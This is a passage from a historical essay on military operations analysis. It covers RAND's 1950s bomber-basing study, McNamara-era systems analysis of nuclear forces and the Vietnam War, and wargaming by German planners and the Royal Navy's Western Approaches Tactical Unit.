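The study that made the new approach famous began in 1951. As the story is usually told, the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked how to build overseas bases at the lowest cost. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a logician, decided that the first question should be what the bases were for.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew America's long-range nuclear bombers, expected to have about 1,600 B-47s by 1956. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from Soviet industry. SAC therefore planned to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and move them to overseas bases when war began. They would take off from those bases and return to them after each raid.

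Basing bombers overseas seemed efficient because a bomber with a shorter distance to fly can make more trips. Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, spoke of 15 or 20 missions a month from a nearby base and two or three from the United States. Wohlstetter and Rowen used a smaller ratio, with a force overseas able to mount a little over two and a half times as many strikes as one based in the United States. Even at that ratio, the overseas force could do the same work with less than 40 per cent of the bombers.

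Distance also raised costs. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) reported that using tankers to refuel a B-47 in the air cost three times as much as operating it within its normal radius if the target was 3,600 miles away, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles.

### Adding a Soviet first strike

Wohlstetter's team assumed that the Soviets would attack first. Bases close to Soviet targets were also close to Soviet bombers, and there would be too little warning to get aircraft off most overseas bases. Five-sixths of those bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor. A single 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most of them.

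This could cancel the advantage of being close. Suppose that 1,000 bombers overseas can each fly two and a half times as often as 1,000 bombers at home. If a surprise attack destroys 70 per cent of the bombers overseas and 20 per cent of those at home, the 300 bombers left overseas can fly as many missions as 750 bombers at home, which is fewer than the 800 left at home can fly.

The team compared several ways of basing the B-47s. One kept SAC's plan to operate from overseas but added radar, fighters and better-protected airfields. In another, the bombers flew from the United States and refuelled only in the air. The team preferred a third, in which the bombers flew from the United States and landed briefly at overseas bases to refuel. The table gives the three-year cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets while the Soviets used 30, 120 or 240 atomic bombs against SAC.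 It excludes the cost of what the Air Force already owned.

| How the B-47s operate | 30 bombs | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From overseas bases near the Soviet Union | $28.4 billion | $42.5 billion | $59.8 billion |
| From the United States, refuelling in the air | $36.0 billion | $41.8 billion | $59.6 billion |
| From the United States, refuelling on the ground overseas | $18.3 billion | $22.3 billion | $30.2 billion |

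Most of the increase in the first row is the cost of replacing bombers destroyed on the ground. To replace them, the overseas force needed 580 spare bombers in the lightest attack and 3,020 in the heaviest. The larger figure is almost twice the number of B-47s SAC expected to own.

Allowing for a first strike narrowly reversed the ranking of overseas operation and air refuelling. It did not reverse the ranking of overseas operation and ground refuelling, because ground refuelling was probably cheaper even without a strike. The 580 spare bombers cost roughly $10 million each, so leaving them out would reduce the cost of the overseas system to about $23 billion, still well above the $18.3 billion for ground refuelling. Operating a wing of bombers from overseas added more than 50 per cent to its peacetime cost, while a refuelling base added only about 15 per cent, before defences and expected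 damage.

Attacking the refuelling bases would also have gained the Soviets less. At bases near the Soviet border, bombers would stay on the ground for only two or three hours at a time, at irregular intervals. The plan included about 60 bases, roughly twice as many as the traffic required, so Soviet attacks would often hit empty airfields. Runways and buried fuel tanks are much harder to destroy than parked aircraft.

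It made things worse to move the operating bases back, out of reach of the shorter-range Soviet bombers, though this was an obvious compromise. Under the 120-bomb attack, the better of the two versions the team costed came to $50.2 billion, compared with $42.5 billion for the forward bases. The bombers still had too little warning to escape, and they also needed more tankers.

Wohlstetter and colleagues also estimated how many targets each system could destroy on a fixed budget of $40 billion under the 120-bomb attack. Bombers refuelled on the ground destroyed 501 targets, those operated from overseas 165, and those refuelled in the air 88. The gap is wider than the gap in cost because money not spent on tankers or replacements buys more bombers, which swamp the Soviet defences. The same effect had favoured Paxson's turboprops, but Wohlstetter's team used the same aircraft in every system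 and considered the crews' chances of survival when comparing flight routes.

Some assumptions favoured the preferred system and others worked against it. The team left out much of the indirect damage from attacks on overseas bases, such as lost fuel and dead mechanics. Including it would have made operating from those bases look worse. But in the 240-bomb case, the team let the Soviets strike twice for every strike by the overseas force.

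The comparison's most generous assumption was that every American base lay well inside the radar network. Many real bases were too close to its edge to get enough warning of an attack. Without that warning, 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the United States, compared with less than 20 per cent if the warning was adequate. All the systems depended on better warning, but the recommended one relied on it throughout the war because its bombers returned home after every raid.

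### The briefings and the decision

RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), gives the dates. Vandenberg asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952, and the team finished it in 1953. The team briefed the Air Staff and several commands, in a series usually put at about 90 briefings. An Air Staff committee examined the team's work and reported in September 1953. That autumn the Air Force's leaders accepted the main recommendation, to use overseas bases chiefly for refuelling. The full report came out in April 1954.

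SAC was the hardest audience to persuade. Accounts of its resistance rely heavily on participants' memories, but its reasons are easy to understand. It had its own war plan, and money spent on protecting airfields could have bought more bombers. Its commander, Curtis LeMay, also did not expect to wait for a Soviet attack. Robert Sprague, a businessman who worked on a presidential review of defence in 1957, recalled LeMay telling him that reconnaissance would reveal Soviet preparations and that SAC would then strike first.

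If LeMay was right, a calculation that began with a Soviet surprise attack addressed the wrong question. RAND replied in 1956 that an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide to attack first, and might lose surprise in the process. RAND also argued that the government would need a protected force to deter the Soviets while it prepared. The second argument is stronger because it holds even for a country that intends to attack first.

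SAC's defenders could also point to war games in which the Soviets devastated the United States and SAC still struck back with devastating force. RAND objected that the organisers of some of these games had assumed how much warning SAC would get. The Soviet players had no chance to reduce that warning by flying around or under the radar, as a real attacker would try to do.

The system the Air Force built only partly matched the recommendation. The Air Force kept most of its bombers in the United States, a radar line across the Arctic came into service in 1957, and crews began standing alert, ready to take off quickly. But from 1957 to 1965 SAC also kept B-47s on alert in England, Morocco and Spain. This was less dangerous than moving the whole force overseas during a war, though it still left bombers on the ground close to the Soviet Union.

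The Air Force also bought more than 700 KC-135 jet tankers and came to rely on refuelling in the air, which the study had rated as very expensive. The study had estimated costs for older propeller-driven tankers and converted bombers, so its estimates may have been right at the time, but the later choice shows how a new aircraft could change the options.

### How much the study changed

Bruce L. R. Smith, a political scientist who wrote the best-known case study of the episode in the 1960s, presented it as a clear success for outside experts. He thought it had changed Air Force policy and saved about $1 billion in overseas construction. RAND also used the base study in teaching. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964), a collection of lectures for officials on the strengths and possible abuses of analysis, included it as a case history. By then several RAND analysts were working in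 the Pentagon, and their success made the story more attractive to tell.

Hounshell agrees that the study contributed greatly to RAND's success in the 1950s. But he complains that Smith and later historians, including Fred Kaplan and Gregg Herken, interpreted RAND largely through this one study, which he compares to describing an elephant from its tail. His criticism is about RAND's history and does not settle how much the study changed the bases.

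The best evidence for doubting the report's influence is in the report itself. Wohlstetter's team wrote that the Air Force was already moving towards the system they preferred. It had chosen most of the necessary regions and planned for its heavy bombers to fly from home and stop overseas for fuel.

But the report dates the change for medium bombers to early 1954, when the team had been giving briefings for about a year and the Air Force had already accepted the main recommendation. The study could easily have caused that change. Most likely, RAND persuaded the Air Force to use a method on its B-47s that it already planned to use for other aircraft, and to do so sooner than it otherwise would have. Smith's billion-dollar figure is harder to defend, because it requires knowing what the Air Force would have built without the advice.

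People came to take a simpler message from the study than the one it had given. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* reports that Wohlstetter had to assure an Air Force general that he did not want to abandon overseas bases and regarded them as "indispensable". He had a good case, since the system he recommended could not work without them.

### Evidence from a war that never came

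The Soviet Union never attacked SAC, but that is poor evidence that RAND's advice made SAC safer. The Soviets also did not attack in 1956, when RAND concluded that a sensible surprise attack could still prevent SAC from mounting a sizable reply. They may have had no wish to attack, or may have feared even a feeble reply.

Some parts of the model could be tested without a war. The Air Force could check whether it could refuel a wing of B-47s in the planned two hours. It could send its own aircraft against the radar network from unexpected directions, or call a surprise alert and count how many bombers took off within the warning time. A bad result would be very informative, because crews who cannot leave in time on a quiet day will not do better under attack, but a good result would be less informative if the crews had guessed that a test was coming. By 1956 such tests suggested that SAC was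 even less ready than RAND had assumed.

Estimates now put the Soviet stockpile at around 400 nuclear weapons in 1956, so the Soviets had enough to send 120 against SAC. That does not show that Soviet crews could have delivered them, or that anyone in Moscow planned to. The follow-up study was less accurate about missiles. It relied on an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would be able to attack with intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, but they had only a handful by then.

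The study might have measured the wrong thing even if it had forecast the fighting perfectly. The table shows the cost of destroying industrial targets. Lewis (1981) argues in *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough* that an atomic attack would probably not have knocked the Soviet Union out of a major war. If so, ground refuelling was a cheap way to destroy targets whose loss might not have won the war. Deterrence depended on whether Soviet leaders found the prospect of an attack frightening enough. Wohlstetter's team accepted that bases near the front had an advantage in slowing an advancing Soviet army, because they could respond faster to changing needs.

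A general in 1953 did not have the later evidence, but he could check whether the recommendation still held when the assumptions changed. Ground refuelling was the cheapest system whether the Soviets used 30 bombs or 240, so he did not need to know which figure was right. Paxson's turboprops would have failed a similar check if someone had put a high enough value on the crews.

This kind of check covers only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary. The table varies the number of Soviet bombs but always gives the American bases good warning, and a missile would give almost none. In February 1954, two months before the full report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against missiles, and that the Soviets might have them by the end of the decade.

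## Cost-effectiveness studies and Vietnam field data under McNamara

In the 1950s, an Air Force general could ignore RAND advice he found absurd, but that became harder when Robert McNamara, previously president of the Ford Motor Company, became Secretary of Defense in January 1961. McNamara made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, the Pentagon's comptroller. Hitch hired Alain Enthoven, a 30-year-old economist who had joined RAND in 1956, to compare weapons and forces. Enthoven became Deputy Comptroller for Systems Analysis in 1961 and Assistant Secretary of Defense in 1965 (oral history interview with Enthoven, 1968).

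Every year Enthoven drafted a memorandum on nuclear strategy, the forces it needed and their cost. Glenn Kent was an Air Force general in the Pentagon's research directorate, which was a rival of Enthoven's office, and the two men sometimes argued heatedly. Kent still praised the memoranda as logical and short in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). He recalled that McNamara's team took the service chiefs' comments on the drafts seriously, but that the chiefs had no veto.

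### What one more missile adds

Enthoven's office relied on marginal comparison, asking what the next weapon would add and what else the same money could buy. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Another 400 would cost as much as the first but raise those shares only to 39 and 77 per cent.

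The figures show where extra warheads stop adding much destruction, but not how much is enough to deter an attack. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, the standard officials adopted was the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith called this a "judgment" by the Secretary.

Calculating how much each additional weapon would add could show that an officer's argument for buying more was a reason to buy fewer. One Air Force general wanted to aim two Minuteman missiles at every Soviet missile silo, arguing that a Minuteman had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Kent pointed out that a second missile would then raise the chance of destroying the silo by only 9 percentage points (0.1 × 0.9). If a single missile's chance was 60 per cent, as Kent assumed, the second would add 24 points.

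The general complained to Curtis LeMay, by then head of the Air Force, that Kent was selling the service "down the river". According to Kent, LeMay opened a meeting by saying he intended to demote Kent to colonel, but walked out without doing so after hearing the arithmetic. Kent had in fact helped the Air Force by persuading Enthoven to allow one missile for each Soviet silo. Enthoven had planned to aim none at the silos, because the Soviets would already have launched most of the missiles in them.

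### The officers' complaint

Many officers thought civilians who had never commanded anything were taking over decisions that required military experience. In 1963 Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, wrote that he was apprehensive of the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual. That May, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is the Stage Being Set for a Political Power Grab* accused McNamara of treating senators and the services with contempt, though it accepted his right to award contracts.

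The complaint that the civilians lacked experience was weakest on nuclear war, where, as Kent remarked, nobody had any. Officers did better when they answered the civilians with calculations of their own. In the mid-to-late 1960s three civilian analysts criticised the nuclear war plan that a joint staff had drawn up at Strategic Air Command's headquarters. They called it "ridiculous" to aim 200 warheads at a suspected missile defence around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Kent took the planners' assumption of 40 sites with 15 interceptors each, and supposed that each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. He calculated that if the Americans fired 1,000 warheads and ignored the defence, 520 would reach their targets. If they first fired 200 of those at the sites, 694 would. The civilians declined to get into "a numbers game", and their report went no further.

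Kent won the argument, but his answer depended on using 80 per cent, the top of the 20 to 80 range that intelligence officers had given. At 20 per cent, his own method gives 938 warheads getting through if the planners aim one at each site, and 800 if they aim five. He defended the higher figure as prudent worst-case planning. The figure of 15 interceptors was also a guess, and he was surprised that the civilians did not question it. Western intelligence later concluded that the Tallinn system was for shooting down aircraft, so the civilians had been right to be suspicious but had failed to make the case.

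### The price of defending against missiles

Kent's own study had more effect on policy than any of these quarrels. By his account, Enthoven's office set up a group early in 1964 to study 18 questions about nuclear forces. Kent thought this was hopeless and suggested combining several of them into the question of how far, and by what means, the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack. The group's leader said he had no time, so Harold Brown, who ran the research directorate, told Kent to do the study himself. A first version, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), is dated 21 January, so the work may have begun earlier than Kent remembered.

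His team used census data to divide American cities into circles with a five-mile radius, roughly the area a one-megaton bomb would devastate, and ranked them by population. The top two were in Manhattan. The team assumed that the Soviets would aim each missile where it did the most damage, and would change their aim once they saw the defences. Ignoring that reaction would have made any defence look better than it was.

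The team then plotted, for each kind of defence, how many more people would survive as spending rose. Every curve flattened. If the next billion dollars saves more people when spent on shelters than on interceptors, the planner should move money to shelters until the two are equal. On this basis, keeping 70 per cent of Americans alive would cost $28 billion:

- $12.8 billion for defence against missiles
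- about $6 billion for missiles to hit Soviet weapons before launch
- $5.2 billion for civil defence, mainly fallout shelters
- about $3 billion for defence against bombers
- about $1 billion for hunting submarines

The Soviets could respond by building more missiles, so Kent compared what the Americans would have to spend on limiting damage with what the Soviets would have to spend on causing it. In the published report, the ratio was 0.8 at 70 per cent survival and 1.7 at 90 per cent. A ratio below one means the defender spends less than the attacker, so on those figures the Americans could have afforded to aim for 70 per cent survival. But the team had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate for the rouble, and realised late that this made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When the team assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the ratios rose to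 roughly 2 to 1 and 6 to 1. Kent says that McNamara saw these revised figures.

The revised figures come from Kent's memory, and the exchange rate cannot explain all of the change, because cheaper Soviet missiles should raise both ratios by about the same factor, and the factor that raises 0.8 to 2 would raise 1.7 to a little over 4. The case against trying to save 90 per cent of the population is strong with either set of figures, but the conclusion at 70 per cent depends on the correction.

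At 2 to 1, if the Soviet Union spent another $5 billion on missiles, the United States would have to spend another $10 billion to keep survival at 70 per cent. The American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one, so the United States could have kept this up for some time. McNamara objected partly to the result, since critics would point out that 70 per cent survival meant about 60 million dead. He told Kent's team that the United States would probably not win this race and should negotiate a treaty limiting defences instead. Many people thought it perverse for a government to agree not to defend its own cities.

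Kent wrote that limiting damage then disappeared from the 1964 memorandum as an objective, but the change was slower than that. In February 1965 McNamara still described it to Congress as one of the two purposes of America's nuclear forces. The Joint Chiefs wanted to deploy a missile defence, and in September 1966 a panel of outside experts reported in the Defense Science Board's *Ballistic Missile Defense* that the country could build one quickly and keep it effective against China and possibly the Soviet Union. The panel assessed feasibility, whereas Kent had worked out the cost of keeping up with an opponent who responds.

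In September 1967 McNamara argued in a speech that a heavy missile defence would only provoke the Soviets to add missiles, but he ended by announcing a light defence against China. The decision had gone partly against him. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed in 1972, under another president. Kent's study was not the only influence on McNamara's position, as the presidents' science advisers had also said that the defence would not stop a Soviet attack. When the Soviets began building a defence around Moscow, the Pentagon used it to justify putting several warheads on each American missile, which was good evidence for Kent's reasoning.

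### The TFX

McNamara himself made the decisions behind the TFX, later called the F-111, although critics of his analysts often cited it. In 1961 he ordered the Air Force and the Navy to develop one aircraft jointly, although the Air Force wanted a long-range low-level bomber and the Navy wanted a fighter light enough for carriers. Boeing and General Dynamics competed for the contract through four rounds. According to American Heritage, the generals and admirals on the selection board unanimously judged Boeing's design better and cheaper; McNamara chose General Dynamics on 21 November 1962.

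McNamara gave two main reasons. General Dynamics's Air Force and Navy versions shared many more parts than Boeing's, and he thought Boeing's cost estimates were too optimistic, as FlightGlobal reports. A Senate committee investigated, and the Comptroller General, who audits spending for Congress, found no independent cost study behind McNamara's doubts. McNamara said he had used his own judgment. So he overruled his officers without an analysis from Enthoven's office or anyone else's. According to a 1968 Kirkus review of Robert Art's book on the affair, Art traced the dispute to different criteria and considered the decision less rigorous than most of McNamara's.

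The Navy's version proved too heavy, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1968. The Air Force flew its version until the 1990s. The Navy version's failure supports the officers who had doubted that one aircraft could do both jobs more than it supports the board that preferred Boeing, because Boeing would have had to meet the same conflicting demands.

### Who started the fights in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, could replace them. In March 1967, when Washington had approved about 480,000 troops, he asked for at least 84,000 more and ideally about 200,000 more. *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war known as the Pentagon Papers, calls Systems Analysis the "vanguard"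 of resistance to this request.

Enthoven's staff had detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966 and sorted them by how they began. They did the same in 1969 with 68 fights from October 1966 to May 1968. Thayer's *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (1975) reprints both studies.

| How the fight began | 1967 study | 1969 study |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy attacked or ambushed an American unit | 66% | 47% |
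| A moving American unit was surprised by a dug-in enemy | 13% | 21% |
| An American unit knowingly attacked a dug-in enemy | 5% | 22% |
| An American unit ambushed the enemy | 9% | 7% |
| Both sides were surprised | 7% | 3% |

The 1967 study concluded that the enemy had willingly fought in 84 per cent of cases, the sum of the top three rows. The 1969 study found that the enemy had started 68 per cent, the sum of the top two. The later figure would have been 90 per cent under the 1967 definition. The office sometimes confused the two measures. In 1968 it cited its earlier work as showing that the enemy *initiated* up to 85 per cent of firefights, although the enemy had attacked first in only 66 per cent.

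Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and dramatic battles are more likely to be written about. Historians have also since challenged the Second World War figures of S. L. A. Marshall, one of the two men who compiled the accounts. But an Army study of different battles found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of them, and Westmoreland's headquarters had admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse to fight.

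If the enemy could decide when to fight, it could also decide roughly how many men to lose. American intelligence estimated that the enemy could replace 3,265 losses a week indefinitely. Enthoven's staff first assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to American troops. With the full 200,000 reinforcements, and at the unusually high loss rate of early 1967, the enemy would lose 3,696 men a week, and wiping it out would take more than ten years. At the average rate for 1966, it would lose 2,460 a week, which it could sustain indefinitely.

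Even those figures were optimistic, because enemy losses did not rise in proportion to American troops. During 1966 American forces grew by 23 per cent and enemy losses by only 13 per cent. Enthoven thought the enemy could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did. He believed that Hanoi was waiting for the American public to tire of the war, and that sending more troops would make this happen sooner by adding casualties and expense. He advised McNamara to send no more troops and to improve the South Vietnamese army.

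### Why the strategy stayed the same

This advice reached both McNamara and the military. Enthoven sent McNamara the figures on 4 May 1967 and urged him to bring them into the debate on troop numbers. The office also printed them in a monthly report, which Thayer edited. About 350 copies of each issue went to readers including the military staffs, Westmoreland's headquarters, the State Department, the CIA and the White House.

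McNamara needed little persuading, because in October 1966 he had already told President Johnson that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon and that the enemy could more than replace its losses. But Johnson also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs. In the summer of 1967 he settled on a ceiling of 525,000 troops, which the Pentagon Papers describe in a heading as "Slightly More of the Same". Enthoven's argument may have helped keep the number down, though Johnson also badly wanted to avoid calling up the reserves.

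Troop numbers needed approval from Washington, but Westmoreland decided how to use the troops, and he did not accept that his strategy was failing. According to the Pentagon Papers, he reported at the end of 1967 that the enemy was losing both fighting power and control of the population. Enthoven and Smith later argued that the war had suffered from too little analysis in Washington. They had an interest in saying so, but their office did lack authority over operations.

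The Army also had substantial objections. In June 1967 the office proposed replacing many large sweeps with small hidden patrols that called in artillery. Marine patrols of this kind had killed or captured 36 of the enemy for every man lost, compared with 6.7 in conventional operations. The Army Staff replied that patrols often could not tell how many people a bombardment had killed, and that there was not enough artillery and air support for so many patrols. It also said that large operations destroyed supplies and kept big enemy units away from villages, benefits that the ratios did not measure.

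In a statistical test in September 1968, the office found that changes in the number of enemy attacks accounted for 87 per cent of the monthly variation in American deaths from January 1966 to June 1968. The number of large allied operations that met the enemy accounted for only 10 per cent. The Army objected that the comparison was unfair because it counted every enemy attack separately but counted an allied operation once, even if it led to a dozen fights. It added that an army that uses its initiative mainly to avoid combat is not dominating the battlefield. The Army was right about the counting, but its second objection missed the point, since an enemy that only had to outlast the Americans did not need to dominate the battlefield.

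The pattern did not last. When the office repeated the test for July 1968 to November 1969, enemy attacks accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in American deaths, and allied operations for 63 per cent. By then the enemy had lost heavily in its 1968 offensives, and the Americans had moved away from constant pressure on the enemy's main units. Enthoven's finding described how both sides were fighting in 1966 and 1967, and either side could change how it fought.

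### The body count

This work was separate from the body count, though people often confuse the two. The body count was the tally of enemy dead that American units reported and their commanders used to measure progress. Officers had an incentive to inflate it because a high count helped their careers. Such figures were in doubt before the American ground war began. In November 1964, Maxwell Taylor, then ambassador in Saigon, wrote that he had "no plausible explanation" for the Viet Cong's strength if reports of their losses were even roughly right, according to Time.

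Enthoven's staff argued that even an accurate body count would not show that the strategy was working, because the enemy largely controlled how many men it lost. They still used reported losses in their calculations, including the comparison that favoured small patrols. If the reports were exaggerated, their main argument would be stronger, since true losses would be even further below what the enemy could replace. They also knew the records were poor. Reports on 77 operations in 1966 claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured, but the staff could work out how the losses had happened in only 3,600 cases.

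## Wargames that changed tactics and plans

Enthoven's staff drew their conclusions from firefights that had already happened. Planners use wargames to study battles that nobody has fought.

### How a game produces advice

*German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) describes how German officers ran their games before the Second World War. A director wrote the opening situation and divided the players into two sides. Each commander learned only what he would have known in a real war. The sides sent in their orders, and the director or an umpire decided what happened and told each side what it could see of the result. The game then jumped ahead to the next important decision. If a commander made a mistake, the director was supposed to say nothing and let the consequences follow.

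Umpires in early Prussian wargames looked up losses in complicated tables. Many officers found this tedious, and in the 1870s reformers argued that the umpire should decide from his own tactical experience. The games became quicker and more popular, but their results depended heavily on one officer's judgment.

A game ended with a discussion that lasted perhaps half a day. The director picked out the most instructive moments, explained how he would have acted, and reminded the players that no military problem has a standard solution. He then usually ordered written studies of the problems they had run into. Much of the advice came from the discussion and these studies, and it could be useful whichever side had won.

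In the winter of 1938–39 Karl Dönitz ran a wargame of group attacks by U-boats on convoys in the open Atlantic. He concluded that he could not control the attacks themselves from shore, so he planned to have an officer in a U-boat near the convoy direct them. He ordered suitable radio equipment for some of the boats under construction, but during the war he directed the wolf packs from shore. He also used the game to argue that Germany needed at least 300 U-boats.

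A single play of a wargame is weak evidence of how often a plan would work. Suppose a good plan wins 80 per cent of the time and a mediocre one wins 50 per cent. One win is only 1.6 times as likely with the good plan, so a planner who initially thought a plan equally likely to be good or mediocre should be only 62 per cent confident that it is good after it wins once. Ten wins in ten independent plays would be about 110 times as likely with the good plan. But replays are rarely independent, because the same players remember what happened last time, and an umpire who overrates a radar's range will overrate it in all ten games.

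Playing a wargame once can be enough to expose a flaw, though, because planners can then check it in other ways. In April 1940 General Georg-Hans Reinhardt rehearsed his tank corps's approach to the river Meuse. He found that his corps could get past the one in front only if the infantry beside them halted at the Belgian border and let it through. He could confirm this with a map and a timetable.

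### Gilbert Roberts and the Wrens

Gilbert Roberts set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in January 1942, on the top floor of the Royal Navy's headquarters in Liverpool. He was a former officer who had left the Navy with tuberculosis, and most of his staff were young members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens. They moved model ships across a marked floor while visiting officers watched through peepholes, so that each officer saw only what he would see from his own ship.

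*The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) tells the familiar story. Admiral Percy Noble, who commanded the Western Approaches, told Roberts to carry on but not to bother him. Roberts restaged the battle for HG.76, a convoy that U-boats had attacked in December 1941. One U-boat had sunk a ship in the middle of the convoy, which was hard to explain if, as officers widely believed, U-boats fired from outside it. Roberts telephoned Admiral Max Horton, a submariner in the First World War, and asked whether he would ever have attacked from among the merchant ships. Horton replied that it was the only way to press home an attack.

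That night Roberts and two Wrens, Jean Laidlaw and Janet Okell, worked out how a U-boat might attack a convoy. It would enter from behind, on the surface, fire at close range, then dive and wait for the ships to pass overhead. At the time, escorts usually rushed outwards, dropping depth charges at random. Roberts played the U-boat, and the two women lined the escorts up around the convoy and had them sweep for him as the merchant ships sailed on. They found him immediately. Noble watched a demonstration the next morning and was so impressed that he had a message sent to Churchill. Laidlaw named the manoeuvre Raspberry, after the rude noise, which was aimed at Hitler.

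Horton succeeded Noble in November 1942. He visited the unit, played a U-boat captain against Okell and lost five times in a row.

The experiment on the first night was weaker evidence than it sounds, because Roberts moved the U-boat the way he thought real captains did. He showed that the manoeuvre would catch a boat that dived and waited inside the convoy, but not that German boats did this. Horton's opinion was some evidence, though he was describing what a British submariner would have done in the First World War. The Navy also had better sources. Lloyd (2021), in *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, notes that the German aces had been attacking from inside convoys since 1940, and that the Navy had captured one of the best of them, Otto Kretschmer, in 1941. The tactic can hardly have been a complete mystery when Roberts arrived.

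### The 2025 revision

Most of this story comes from Roberts himself. According to Carlson's *Western Approaches Tactical Unit* (2025), both main books about the unit rely on Roberts's unpublished memoirs, which he wrote mostly in the 1960s, when his health and memory were poor. Carlson, a naval wargame designer, compared them with the Navy's wartime instructions and other records.

He found that Raspberry was a modified version of Buttercup, a manoeuvre invented by Frederic Walker. Walker was an anti-submarine specialist who had commanded the escorts of HG.76 and sunk four U-boats in that battle. In both manoeuvres, the escorts tried to force the U-boat under water and then search for it systematically. The manoeuvres differed mainly in how much of the convoy's edge the escorts covered and whether they first searched by eye or with asdic, the British name for sonar.

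| Manoeuvre | In use | Area the escorts covered | First search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttercup | 1941 | One side of the convoy | By eye |
| Raspberry | May 1942 to May 1943 | All round the convoy | Asdic |
| Banana | From May 1943 | All round the convoy | By eye |

Roberts's team probably took more than a month to develop Raspberry, and escorts seem to have first used it in May 1942. A year later the Navy replaced it with Banana, which went back to Walker's order of searching. Covering the whole perimeter was still an improvement, because at night the escorts might not know which side the attack had come from.

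The unit has also received credit for defeating the acoustic torpedo, which homed on the noise of a ship's propellers and first appeared in September 1943. *Women winning battles*, from the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, credits the Wrens with modelling a response that foiled the weapon for the rest of the war. Carlson attributes that response, a manoeuvre called Step Aside, to civilian engineers in another department. He adds that acoustic torpedoes had hit nearly two dozen escorts by the end of the war. Roberts's earlier and more cautious claim, that they hit no escort that carried out the manoeuvre properly, is almost impossible to disprove.

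Carlson makes the strongest claim about Horton's five defeats. He thinks that Roberts, the umpire, skewed the results, and says, "He cheated." Horton's biographer told the story differently, but that difference is weak evidence of cheating. In any case, the games were meant to demonstrate a search tactic that Roberts's own unit had produced, so the score shows very little about how the tactic would work at sea.

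Carlson is less convincing when he denies that U-boats fired from inside the convoy. Lloyd and colleagues describe this as the aces' favourite method, while Lloyd's earlier thesis treats shots from outside as more common. Roberts seems to have assumed that all captains did what the most daring ones did.

Carlson has the better evidence about who invented the tactics. Carlson used documents from the time, and the version of Raspberry printed in the Navy's instructions does not match the manoeuvre in Roberts's memoirs. Lloyd and colleagues, also writing in 2025, still credit the unit with creating highly effective tactics, but they cite the two books that depend on those memoirs.

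The training is much less open to dispute. About 5,000 officers took the unit's one-week course between March 1942 and July 1945. Most escort captains were reservists or wartime volunteers who had never been formally taught to hunt submarines. The staff gave them lectures, then had them make the decisions themselves on the game floor. Carlson considers the training the unit's main achievement, and he is probably right.

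No one knows how many ships the course saved. *A Game of Birds and Wolves* (Fighting Sailor, 2020), a review of Parkin's book in *The Naval Review*, repeats his account of convoy ONS.5 as the high point of the unit's work. In the spring of 1943 the convoy's escorts used the unit's tactics against about 30 U-boats, in a battle that both Horton and Dönitz considered pivotal. But much else was improving for the Allies that spring, and no one seems to have compared the results of captains who had taken the course with those of captains who had not.

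The unit may also have helped Horton get more ships. According to Lloyd, Horton asked Churchill at the end of March 1943 for groups of warships that could race to any convoy in trouble, and used the unit's modelling to support his case. Churchill gave him 15 more warships. But after that month's heavy losses, Churchill had good reason to agree even without a game.

### The attack through the Ardennes

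In early 1940 the German army planned to invade France with its main effort in the north, through Belgium. Erich von Manstein, the chief of staff of Army Group A, had argued since October for moving the main effort to his own sector in the centre. Under his plan, German tanks would drive through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, cross the Meuse at Sedan and continue to the Channel, trapping the Allied armies that advanced into Belgium. Franz Halder, chief of the Army General Staff, resisted the idea and had Manstein transferred to an infantry corps.

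Halder's own staff had already wargamed a thrust through the Ardennes. According to Vego, they played it between Christmas and New Year, with the head of army intelligence on the western powers commanding the Allied side, and the thrust worked very well. In another game, they plotted each vehicle column's position on the Ardennes roads to see how long the tanks would take. They could check the roads against maps and aerial photographs, but they had no similar way to check how quickly the French would react, which the intelligence officer had decided in the first game.

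Manstein held a last game at Koblenz on 7 February, before he left. At that point the plan sent only Heinz Guderian's tank corps across the Meuse at Sedan. Melvin, in *Manstein and Sichelschnitt*, writes that the players found this very difficult and concluded that the attack needed more tanks. Halder, who was watching, wrote in his diary that he saw "no sense in the armoured corps attacking alone" on the fifth day of the offensive. He thought the high command should decide by the third day whether to launch a concerted attack over the river.

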